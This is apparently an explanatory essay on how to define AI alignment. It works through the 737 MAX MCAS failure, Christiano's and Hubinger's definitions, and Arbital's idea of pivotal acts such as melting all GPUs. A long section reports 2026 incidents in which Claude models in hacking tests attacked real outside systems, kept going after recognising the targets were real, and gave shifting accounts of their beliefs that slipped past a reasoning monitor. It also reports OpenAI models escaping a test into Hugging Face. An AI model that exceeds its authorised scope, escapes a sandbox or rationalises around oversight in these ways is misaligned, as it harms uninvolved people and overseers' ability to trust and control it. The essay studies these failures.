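Members of the writer's discussion group argued that the sensors are part of the system too, and that the system as a whole was misaligned because it did not do what its designers intended. The writer agreed but answered that MCAS itself was still aligned, so an aligned AI inside a misaligned system can do severe harm.

This concedes more than Christiano's definition requires. A loyal assistant with bad eyesight is still loyal, even if we count the eyes as part of the assistant. Likewise, if the imagined AI is aligned without its sensor, attaching a broken sensor makes it less competent but doesn't give it a new aim. The writer changed the definition of alignment along with the system's boundary, calling the larger system misaligned because of what it did and the smaller one aligned because of what it was trying to do.

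The boundary still matters because it determines what information an agent had and could have used. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS received readings from only one, so it could not have detected a disagreement between them. An AI with access to both would be more like the train-switching AI with a camera. If it ignored a disagreement, either its competence or its motive could be at fault.

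A wider system boundary includes the pilots. On 28 October the aircraft, sensor and software were the same as on the following day, but somebody on board knew which switches to use, so the larger system worked. If the boundary also includes Boeing and the FAA, the system contains agents that certainly have motives. The FAA delegates part of its certification work to "authorized representatives" employed by the manufacturer. At least four of these representatives at Boeing had prepared, reviewed, approved or received the documents with the ten-second result. This is a principal–agent problem between people, and it would have arisen even if MCAS had been purely mechanical.

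Outcome alignment also has difficulties here. MCAS was plainly not aligned judging by the results, but whether it was aligned ex ante depends on whose evidence counts. Teal thought the system he signed off on was safe. The engineer who wrote the 2012 email had reason to worry, and after the Lion Air crash everyone did. One commenter suggested a simpler test, under which an AI is aligned with someone if that person will not regret deploying it. But Boeing regretted deploying MCAS only after a sensor had failed, so this test raises the same problem as the train on Monday and the train on Tuesday.

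### Motive and competence

Shah called Christiano's separation of an assistant's motives from its errors a "motivation–competence" split and compared it with an older way of dividing the work, in which researchers first define exactly what an AI should do and then build a machine that optimises for that definition. A slight error in the definition can be disastrous, because a powerful optimiser will pursue whatever the definition literally rewards. Shah thought an AI with good motives could still make mistakes but was much less likely to cause human extinction, since it would probably realise that it should help people understand their own values and take no drastic, irreversible step in the meantime.

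In the imagined case, the flight AI lowers the nose after one false reading. When the captain pulls back, the AI takes this as evidence that something is wrong. Its good motives protect people here only because it can perceive the correction and has time to respond.

Wei Dai doubted that an AI could rely on such caution. Whether an action is irreversible in the sense that matters depends on what one values. If preventing suffering turned out to matter above everything else, spending a year on anything other than stopping the spread of suffering into space might be an irreversible loss. An AI that was very unsure about values would see possible disasters in almost every action, including doing nothing.

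Dai's larger worry was that AI systems might damage human values while trying to help. They could give people so much power so quickly that moral understanding failed to keep up, or answer a request for moral guidance with wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. He thought this risk was comparable to the risk from AI with bad motives, and put each above 20% if AI became superhuman within 20 "subjective years" (time as the thinkers experience it, which can run faster than the calendar).

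Christiano agreed that the corruption of human values was a real problem but thought work on it would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on AI alignment. For alignment, he roughly estimated that the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 subjective years was more than a third, and that in those cases alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the future's value. That gives 1/3 × 20%, or nearly 7%, which is about 0.3% for each year. Dai observed that about 20 people were working full-time on the motives of AI and, as far as he knew, nobody was working full-time on the corruption of human values. He thought at least two people should be, even by Christiano's estimate. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one.

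The two men mostly agreed on what should happen next, and their remaining disagreement about the size of the risks does not depend on the word. The word matters mainly because, as Dai had complained, calling a problem one of competence may give the impression that it will disappear when AI gets smarter, and neither man had shown that this problem would.

### Bad bargains and simulations that suffer

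Christiano also asked Bensinger whether a series of possible disasters would be alignment failures. In several, an AI has good motives and even a sensible degree of doubt, but chooses badly.

Two of Christiano's examples concern a "values handshake", an agreement between rival AI systems to pursue a compromise between their goals instead of competing. In one, the AI cannot work out how to make such an agreement, cautiously avoids it, and loses to its rival because refusing is inefficient. In the other, the AI decides that fierce competition justifies the risk and signs a binding agreement that its users would eventually recognise as a bad deal. In another example, the AI understands consciousness no better than people do, and under pressure from competitors it runs simulations containing so much suffering that people would, on reflection, consider them a catastrophe. Christiano also described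 an AI that gives in to someone who credibly threatens to blow up the world, although its users would later think it should have refused.

He would call none of these alignment problems. People will face questions about bargaining, consciousness and threats whether or not they build AI, and the techniques for answering them probably have little to do with those for building an AI that won't kill everyone. He thought an AI would probably answer many of these questions, but he also expected an AI to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, and that did not make the conjecture an alignment problem. He made an exception for an AI that took control of the world from people and then could never resolve such questions, which would probably be a failure of alignment.

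The forum user zhukeepa had thought of every case on the list as an alignment failure. Zhukeepa expected an AI trying to do the right thing to make a catastrophic mistake of this kind by default, unless it was good enough at working out what is right. To be safe, the AI would have to consult its users before acting.

Christiano thought this part was easy. He argued that an AI might need great sophistication to tell which binding agreements are good, but very little to notice that an agreement constraining all its future behaviour is a big deal and that it should ask first. He accused his critics of imagining an AI that is "really smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others". Dai asked why that was implausible, since Christiano's own method for building AI might produce more ability in some areas than in others.

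Christiano's answer works best when the AI has time to ask its users. But several of his own cases include pressure from competitors, and an AI that stops to consult may lose to one that does not. Consulting also helps only if the users can judge the bargain, and Dai worried that they might not be able to.

Christiano mainly objected that the broad definition has no natural stopping point. He asked whether research into fundamental physics would count as alignment research, and whether making an AI better at predicting the world would too, since better predictions generally lead to better outcomes. If better prediction counted, the definition failed to distinguish alignment from ability, which he called a non-starter.

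Dai accepted part of this. He thought that alignment did include some kinds of prediction, at least those where a mistake could threaten human survival, and he proposed a limit. Alignment would cover problems that AI makes much worse and problems that some element of AI design might best solve or reduce, because AI researchers bear some responsibility for these or can help solve them. In the case of the 737 MAX, this would include writing software that compares two sensors, but not making a sensor that survives a bird strike. The limit is workable and excludes most physics. But it defines what AI researchers ought to work on, so it can't be used to determine whether a given AI is aligned.

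### Hubinger's scheme and Kosoy's criticism

Two years later Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, tried to fit both senses into one structure. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, called an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. This is close to outcome alignment, although it covers only what the agent does and so requires no good results. He then broke impact alignment into two parts:

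intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Both parts depend on the agent's "behavioural objective", which is what it appears to be optimising for, judging by all its behaviour. The agent is intent-aligned if the best possible pursuit of that objective would be impact-aligned. It is capability-robust if it pursues the objective well even in conditions unlike those of its training. Having both properties is sufficient for impact alignment but not necessary, because an AI with a terrible objective may be too weak to do harm, making it impact-aligned without being intent-aligned.

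Hubinger added the reference to the best possible pursuit in response to a discussion in the comments. One reader described a weak robot whose objective is to beat him at chess and which looks harmless because it can only make good moves. A more powerful robot with the same objective might drug his tea. Under Hubinger's final definition, the weak robot is already misaligned, because the best way to pursue its objective includes drugging the tea. This improves on any definition based only on actual behaviour.

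The scheme gives no single answer for MCAS, though. If its objective was to prevent stalls, pursuing that objective perfectly would have been fine, and MCAS failed on capability because it could not cope with a broken sensor. If its objective was to keep the *reported* angle of attack low, it pursued that objective very well, even on the flights that crashed, and it was not intent-aligned. The two objectives produce the same behaviour on every flight with a working sensor. MCAS's behaviour with a broken sensor fits the second objective better, but Boeing meant to build a system with the first.

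Hubinger's version of intent alignment also differs from Christiano's on Dai's example of the AI that overlooks mindcrime, which Christiano had counted as aligned. Hubinger would presumably have to call it misaligned, because he looks at what the AI is in effect optimising for, and the best way to pursue an objective that ignores mindcrime would include creating suffering minds.

A reviewer of *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* described a well-meaning researcher who builds a powerful AI without realising that it is unaligned, and so causes a catastrophe. By Hubinger's arrow, the researcher must lack either intent alignment or capability robustness. The researcher's intentions are good, but the reviewer could not see in what sense capability was missing either. One could say that the researcher was not capable enough to avoid the catastrophe, but then "capability robustness" means little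 more than whatever turns good intentions into good results.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, thought the problem lay in the concept of intent alignment itself, which she considered ill-defined and, as far as it was defined, "a very weak condition". She gave the example of an AI that infers people's values from their behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it will infer something entirely wrong. She asked where to draw the line between being wrong about what the user wants and optimising for something unrelated. Shah answered that the AI in her example was not intent-aligned, though he acknowledged that the matter was fuzzy. His answer is hard to reconcile with Christiano's leniency about the AI that overlooks suffering minds, even though both men were defending the same definition.

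In Kosoy's stranger example, a hostile superintelligence called Beta runs simulations of other worlds. A well-meaning AI, Alpha, comes to believe that it is probably inside one of them, where its user would approve of some irreversible action. Alpha takes the action, but it is in the real world, where the user would never have agreed. Alpha's motives are good throughout, but it has received false data, as MCAS did, and in this case Beta chose the data to produce the worst result. Shah expects honest errors to be mostly small, but that expectation does not hold when an adversary designs the errors.

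Dai found a related problem in combining two agents. Suppose an AI that faithfully imitates a helpful human consults a superintelligent question-answering machine, and carelessly asks something that leads the machine to destroy the world. Shah at first attributed the failure to the imitator's lack of competence. When Dai asked about the two together, Shah said that the combined system failed on motivation, if one insisted on applying the word. Christiano said that the combination was not aligned in situations where the human would ask such a question. Unlike including the broken sensor, including the question-answering machine in the system changes the verdict about motive, because the machine pursues a goal of its own.

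Kosoy wanted to replace the question about motives with a mathematical guarantee. Researchers would specify how an AI learns, state their assumptions about the world, and prove a limit on its "regret", the gap between how well it does and how well the best possible policy would do. Shah doubted that anyone could prove much about a world this complicated without unrealistic assumptions. He compared two machines for telling whether 21 coin tosses gave more heads or more tails. One is easy to build but misreads each toss 1% of the time. The other is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. The first machine names the wrong side in about 3% of cases. Someone relying on the second would have to guess half the time, and so would be wrong in 25% of cases. He meant this only to illustrate why a less reliable method can be the better choice, and the result depends on the numbers.

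The certification of MCAS partly supports both Shah and Kosoy. Boeing had a safety argument with explicit assumptions, including one about how quickly pilots would react. Indonesia's investigators found that, under those assumptions, relying on one sensor "met all certification requirements", as GlobalSpec reported in *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. The assumptions were wrong, which is the danger Shah saw in guarantees. But Kosoy had said that such assumptions need independent checking, and someone at Boeing had already run the test that would have exposed the mistaken assumption about pilots. Examining the software's motives would not have revealed that mistake.

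The main drawback of the narrow definition is that an engineer who learns that an AI is intent-aligned still does not know whether to let it fly an aircraft. The engineer knows only that the AI is not working against its users and will probably accept correction. Under the broad definition, knowing that the AI is aligned would be enough to decide. The drawback of the broad definition is that "not aligned" covers a broken sensor, a careless manager and a hostile AI alike, though they need entirely different repairs.

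In 2018, Bensinger took a position between the two. He wanted alignment to mean that people can use an AI for ambitious work without inadvertently causing anything terrible by the operator's own standards. If the developers failed to foresee something, the system should fail gracefully, and a moral error on their part should not automatically lead to catastrophe. An AI that sincerely wanted to keep an aircraft flying but pushed its nose down 20 times because of one sensor's readings would not meet this standard. The standard does not cover disagreements between people about what an AI should be for, so an operator who wants the aircraft to crash is a separate problem.

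## Claude's break-ins during security tests, and why the verdict changed

Like MCAS, which acted on a false sensor reading, several versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude acted on false information in 2026. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they attacked the systems of real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure how well a model can hack, and turns off the safeguards that normally block such work. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environments. The instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds.

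Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes incidents with three models. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and kept going after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, looked for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it realised the company was real.

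Anthropic called the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It had seen no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had been told to attack a computer system, and the instructions had led them to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. The newest model had also stopped without prompting. On this account, Claude had made the kind of honest mistake that Christiano counts as a failure of competence.

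The July report already contained some evidence against this reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic said that the model's conduct fell short of ideal whatever it believed, but did not call it misaligned.

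Anthropic changed its verdict on 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the same three incidents and a fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic now found that the models' reasoning was biased, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also found them reckless, meaning that they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

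### Editing the record to test a belief

The July verdict rested on the assumption that the models attacked because they thought the targets were simulated. To test this, researchers took the record of a run up to just before a harmful step, changed some of the evidence in it, and let the model continue. They repeated this many times and counted how often the model took the step. If this belief caused the attacks, signs that the target was real should have changed both what the model wrote about the target and what it did.

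Unlike an interview, this method does not rely on the model's account of itself. But the rest of the record is unchanged, so a model may continue partly because its earlier steps were already leading to the same action. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation.

The researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one re-run, it wrote that this looked like the real repository, or else a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was live and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of re-runs, which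 at least suggests that it was avoiding real targets.

Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions.

Its answers to questions also changed with the circumstances. When the researchers paused the record shortly after the model had committed to its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never said so. It admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that no operator would read the answer (27% of the time, up from 13%). When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked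 why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, if that.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that read the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unstated doubts, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

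Another experiment suggests a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models.

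### The research model and Opus 4.7

When its target disappeared, the internal research model at least tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Its reading of the evidence was biased too. It interpreted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time interpreted 66% that way. But when the researchers pointed out the bias, the model conceded at least part of the point every time.

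In July, Anthropic had cited this model's decision to stop as a reason for optimism. The re-runs suggest that the decision was partly luck. When re-run from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know whether they were.

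But evidence did affect this model's behaviour. It backed off every time the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. When told it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, it also quit in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Opus 4.7 had never relied on the belief that the company was simulated. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it was authorised to be there 75% of the time. It usually reasoned that the company must have an arrangement with the organisers, because the company's site was reachable from the exercise. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, with the model acting against the company in 69% of unedited re-runs and 67% of those with the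 extra proof. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model did nothing beyond reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero.

So Opus 4.7's key belief was that it had permission. It held this belief carelessly, questioning its authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs. But when the researchers asked who had given it permission, and whether that covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

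Anthropic is less concerned about the fourth incident, though its assessment is only preliminary. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times and meanwhile broke into an outside system that it took to be part of the exercise.

### Replications and independent evidence

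Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, to test whether the behaviour was more than an accident of a few runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Anthropic advises caution about these rates. A second AI model simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. The models also did severe harm only after writing that the situation was in some way fake, and this time they were right. If they had noticed real flaws in the simulation, their conclusion was justified and less worrying than in the incidents.

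Anthropic's own figures do not support its claim that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every replication. In a test of whether models try to get out of a restricted environment, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. In another scenario, no production model carried out the attack. Mythos 5 was clearly worse than the others only in the capture-the-flag exercises.

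Better support comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, during AISI's tests, Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and AISI had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, had already pointed out this difference.

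In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited AISI's record much as Anthropic had edited its own. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the person under attack was a real human unconnected with the test. They then either let the model resume the task or asked it about the situation. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

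This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which a single plain statement stopped the model from using its original route. The position of the message may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement right before the model's next step, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a summary that was further back in the context with every turn. The momentum effect would predict a weaker response to AISI's clarifications.

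In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models' rates are far below Anthropic's figure of about 30%, though AISI counted a narrower kind of act. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

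METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. By early December 2026, METR had apparently not published any conclusions about Claude.

### How each definition classifies the incidents

The re-runs measured only how the models behaved, such as how they read evidence and whether an instruction could stop them. The damage was the same in September as in July. Anthropic therefore used "alignment failure" in close to the narrow sense both times, and changed its verdict because it had learned more about the agent.

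The harm also required a fault outside the agent, because the test environments were not isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if they had been. In a sealed environment, Mythos 5 would have had the same habits of reasoning but harmed nobody, just as the train-switching AI that ignores its camera harms nobody when the line is empty.

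If outcome alignment depends on results, the models failed in July as plainly as in September, so the verdict did not change. On the ex ante reading, the verdict depends on what Anthropic had reason to believe. While it had good reason to think the environments were sealed, running the tests looked like a good idea. The risk to outsiders is roughly the chance that the seal fails, multiplied by the chance that the model then attacks and by the harm it would do. The re-runs raised the estimated chance of an attack, so they matter to the broad definition too. But Anthropic could make the same tests a good idea again by fixing the seal, without changing the model.

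In July, Anthropic asked whether the harness or the model had failed. The broad definition doesn't require an answer, but Anthropic needed one. If the harness had been the only problem, better isolation would have been enough. A biased model can also get past safeguards that work as designed. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

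In its work on the incident, AISI (2026) uses a third definition, under which a model is aligned if it "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". This definition depends on the agent's behaviour and not its motives, so recklessness counts as misalignment whatever the model believed. MCAS would also count as misaligned, so the definition doesn't distinguish a disloyal agent from a mistaken one.

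The model's developers still share responsibility for its misalignment. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. Anthropic released the other version, which scored slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. The company now considers leaving out that training a mistake, and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

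### Whether a reckless model is trying to do what its controller wants

Anthropic was the controller in its own tests. It wanted the model to find the flag without harming anyone outside the exercise. The instructions mentioned only the flag, but any competent person would have understood that Anthropic didn't want outsiders harmed.

Suppose a client tells a demolition contractor that a building is empty. While setting the charges, the contractor hears voices inside, decides they must be a recording, and carries on. He doesn't want to kill anyone and gains nothing by it. He is trying to do the job he was given, but it would be odd to say he is trying to do what the client wants, because the client would obviously want him to go and look.

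The same distinction applies to the models. A model that aims only to get the flag behaves the same as one that aims to serve Anthropic, until the only way to get the flag is to do something Anthropic would hate. The re-runs are close to the test for the shopper with the apples, which was to explain what the controller wants and see what the shopper does.

Opus 4.7 does fairly well on this test. It wrongly thought it had permission, and it stopped once the operator said otherwise. Christiano allows that an AI can misjudge whether to ask and still be aligned, so he could call this model aligned but careless. The research model is harder to classify. It quit when it had the option, which suggests that it was not trying to get the flag by any means. But it usually carried on after recognising a real company, unless the researchers wrote the conclusion into its reasoning.

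Mythos 5 does worst, though it did not ignore Anthropic's wishes completely. A reminder of the limits usually stopped it, but only for about a turn. Anthropic also found that it had stayed within its assigned task and had not tried to hide what it was doing, which matters because Christiano treats secrecy as a sign that an AI knows its controller would object. On the other hand, when Mythos 5 held back from an attack in AISI's scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 is most naturally described as trying to get the flag, with Anthropic's wishes only weakly limiting how it did so. If so, it was at most slightly intent-aligned during these runs. Its behavior shows that Christiano's definition needs a threshold, which it currently lacks, for how strongly a controller's wishes must guide an agent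 before the agent counts as "trying" to do what the controller wants.

Much depends on whether a model knows that its developers would object, and *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, by Hua and Singh, proposes a way to find out. The paper concerns an attack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models got out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Claude incidents each involved one model working alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents in the OpenAI case coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

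Hua and Singh would tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching its progress closely, and see whether it misbehaves less. Less misbehaviour would be evidence that it knows the researchers would disapprove. They would also use fabricated documents to convince the model that, under a new law, hacking an outside company leads to an investigation and possibly to the model's deletion, and see whether it still attacks. Another of their experiments puts the model in charge of beds in a simulated hospital, with an occupancy rate to maintain, to see how far it will go to report success. They expect such experiments to help explain Claude's behaviour as well.

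The first test is informative mainly if the warning makes a difference. If it doesn't, the model may not know that the researchers would object, or it may know and carry on anyway. Telling the model might fix the first problem but would not fix the second. Even a drop could have an innocent cause, if the warning merely prompts the model to think about limits it had overlooked.

Mythos 5's answers to AISI don't settle the matter for that model, because the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the record. One copy of the model said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Another copy carried on with the attack in the same circumstances and may never have considered the harm. Among the models AISI tested, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Hua and Singh's test avoids this difficulty because it gives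 the warning to the copy that does the work and then measures what that copy does.

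## An AI that destroys the world's AI chips, the standard example of a pivotal act

The train-switching AI, MCAS and Claude all had ordinary jobs, and nobody would have died if their owners had left them switched off. The broad definition of alignment comes from people who were thinking about a different kind of AI. They expected that somebody would eventually build an AI that killed everyone, and they wanted to use a safer AI to prevent this. That use of an AI would be a pivotal act, and the standard example is destroying all the world's GPUs.

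### Which events count

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, people use the term for events that settle whether humanity gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI, or that make a safe outcome drastically more likely.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, and Arbital's list of pivotal events began with an unaligned AI taking over the universe. A participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views pointed out that people mostly used the word for good acts only, and that the old definition confused simple questions. For example, how hard a pivotal act is depends greatly on whether destroying the world counts as one, because that seems much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, the participant rewrote the entry. Arbital now calls the bad events existential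 catastrophes and uses "astronomically significant" for good and bad events together. Success is now part of the definition, so an AI that melts every chip and then kills everyone has not performed a pivotal act.

Arbital also calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should resist. It excludes events that only add a little to something many other things also affect. For example, a funder who fears human extinction might offer grants for AI safety, and a researcher might prefer to write about lorry drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles, because the researcher knows how to finish that paper. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. Each step may be true, but so many other things affect growth and hostility that the effect on humanity's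 survival is probably tiny.

An imaginary theorem-proving machine fails for the same reason. Its builders don't trust it, so they only let it prove mathematical statements they chose in advance. Another program checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the statement is provable. This might help mathematics, which might help alignment research, but nobody knows how to save the world by learning that a theorem is provable.

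By contrast, Arbital counts a task AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. At that speed, a century of thinking takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, so the danger would not be over. But they would be the only such researchers in the world and would have time to check their work while everyone else was rushing.

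Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones bad. The dealer keeps going until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Chess programs and voice assistants are low cards, and although companies may well sell voice assistants before anyone builds a superintelligence, the aces stay in the deck. A joker that permanently kept out all aces would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game went on. One that made a red ace one percentage point more likely would be very welcome, but Arbital does not count it as pivotal.

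The verdict on the last card is debatable. Some critics of pivotal acts think that safety mostly comes from many small improvements, and eighty improvements of one percentage point each would raise 10% to 90%. Arbital leaves small improvements out because nobody can measure such small effects, so the researcher who wants to write about lorry drivers can always claim to have one. If people could reliably estimate each effect, the distinction would be unnecessary.

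Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone unenhanced. It also includes using a task AI to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Borderline cases include a world government that closely monitors dangerous technology and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not count, because they leave the alignment problem unchanged.

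In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a LessWrong writer complained that most people had learned the term from context and that some were using it for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One commenter pointed out that a delay can count if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, six years are enough if some other plan is sure to succeed given six more years. The same commenter said Yudkowsky's own examples would let people delay for as long as they needed. Another commenter blamed the name, saying it sounds like something a journalist might make up, and suggested a duller one such as "gigayear benefit".

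### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

One item on Arbital's list of insignificant events, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has since happened. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

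Yudkowsky was alarmed by the proof. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that it was the mathematical result people had named in advance as the obvious warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

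Arbital's list concerns what a proof changes, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's alarm about what this one reveals. In terms of the cards, the proof is a low card that suggests an ace may be near the top of the deck. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and confirming it made nobody safer from AI. Alpöge's proof resembles the output of Arbital's theorem-proving machine, except that people can keep it and learn from it.

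The methods behind the proof may matter more than the theorem. Yudkowsky expects them to work for anything that developers can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, the methods could be astronomically significant. Williams also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case AI would solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky that AI research will soon speed up, but thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world. These disagreements are about what AI will do next, and they do not make the theorem itself pivotal.

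The Riemann hypothesis already had a place in discussions of AI safety. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI that, when asked to prove it, turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The idea may come from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, and Bostrom used a version of it in *Superintelligence*. Claude needed nothing like that much hardware, but the thought experiment was a warning about an AI with enormous power that cares only about its task, not a prediction of how much hardware a proof requires. An AI that can carry out a pivotal act needs power on that scale, and its makers have to ensure that it uses the power only for the act.

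### Melting the chips

Yudkowsky set out the argument for pivotal acts in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to as well. If the leader held back, or built only an AI too weak to be dangerous, he argued, one of the others would destroy the world. The leader would therefore have to use its AI to stop them.

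His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, though he doesn't recommend doing this. People won't discuss in public any of the pivotal acts he knows of, and he doesn't expect that to change, so he offers burning the GPUs as a "mild overestimate" of the power that an AI would need. He adds that it has to be an overestimate, because if it were the least demanding act that works, he could no longer deny that he was proposing it.

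Suppose the controllers tell an AI to melt every GPU, harm nobody and then stop. The chips are in guarded data centres, offices and bedrooms all over the world, so in Yudkowsky's version the AI uses nanotechnology, here meaning machines small enough to spread everywhere and find them. These machines have to tell a GPU from a chip in a hospital ventilator, and they have to finish before the owners work out what is happening and respond. Once the last GPU has melted, both the machines and the AI have to stop, even though the AI would be well placed to protect the result. The AI presumably runs on GPUs itself, so it would have to destroy its own hardware to finish the job.

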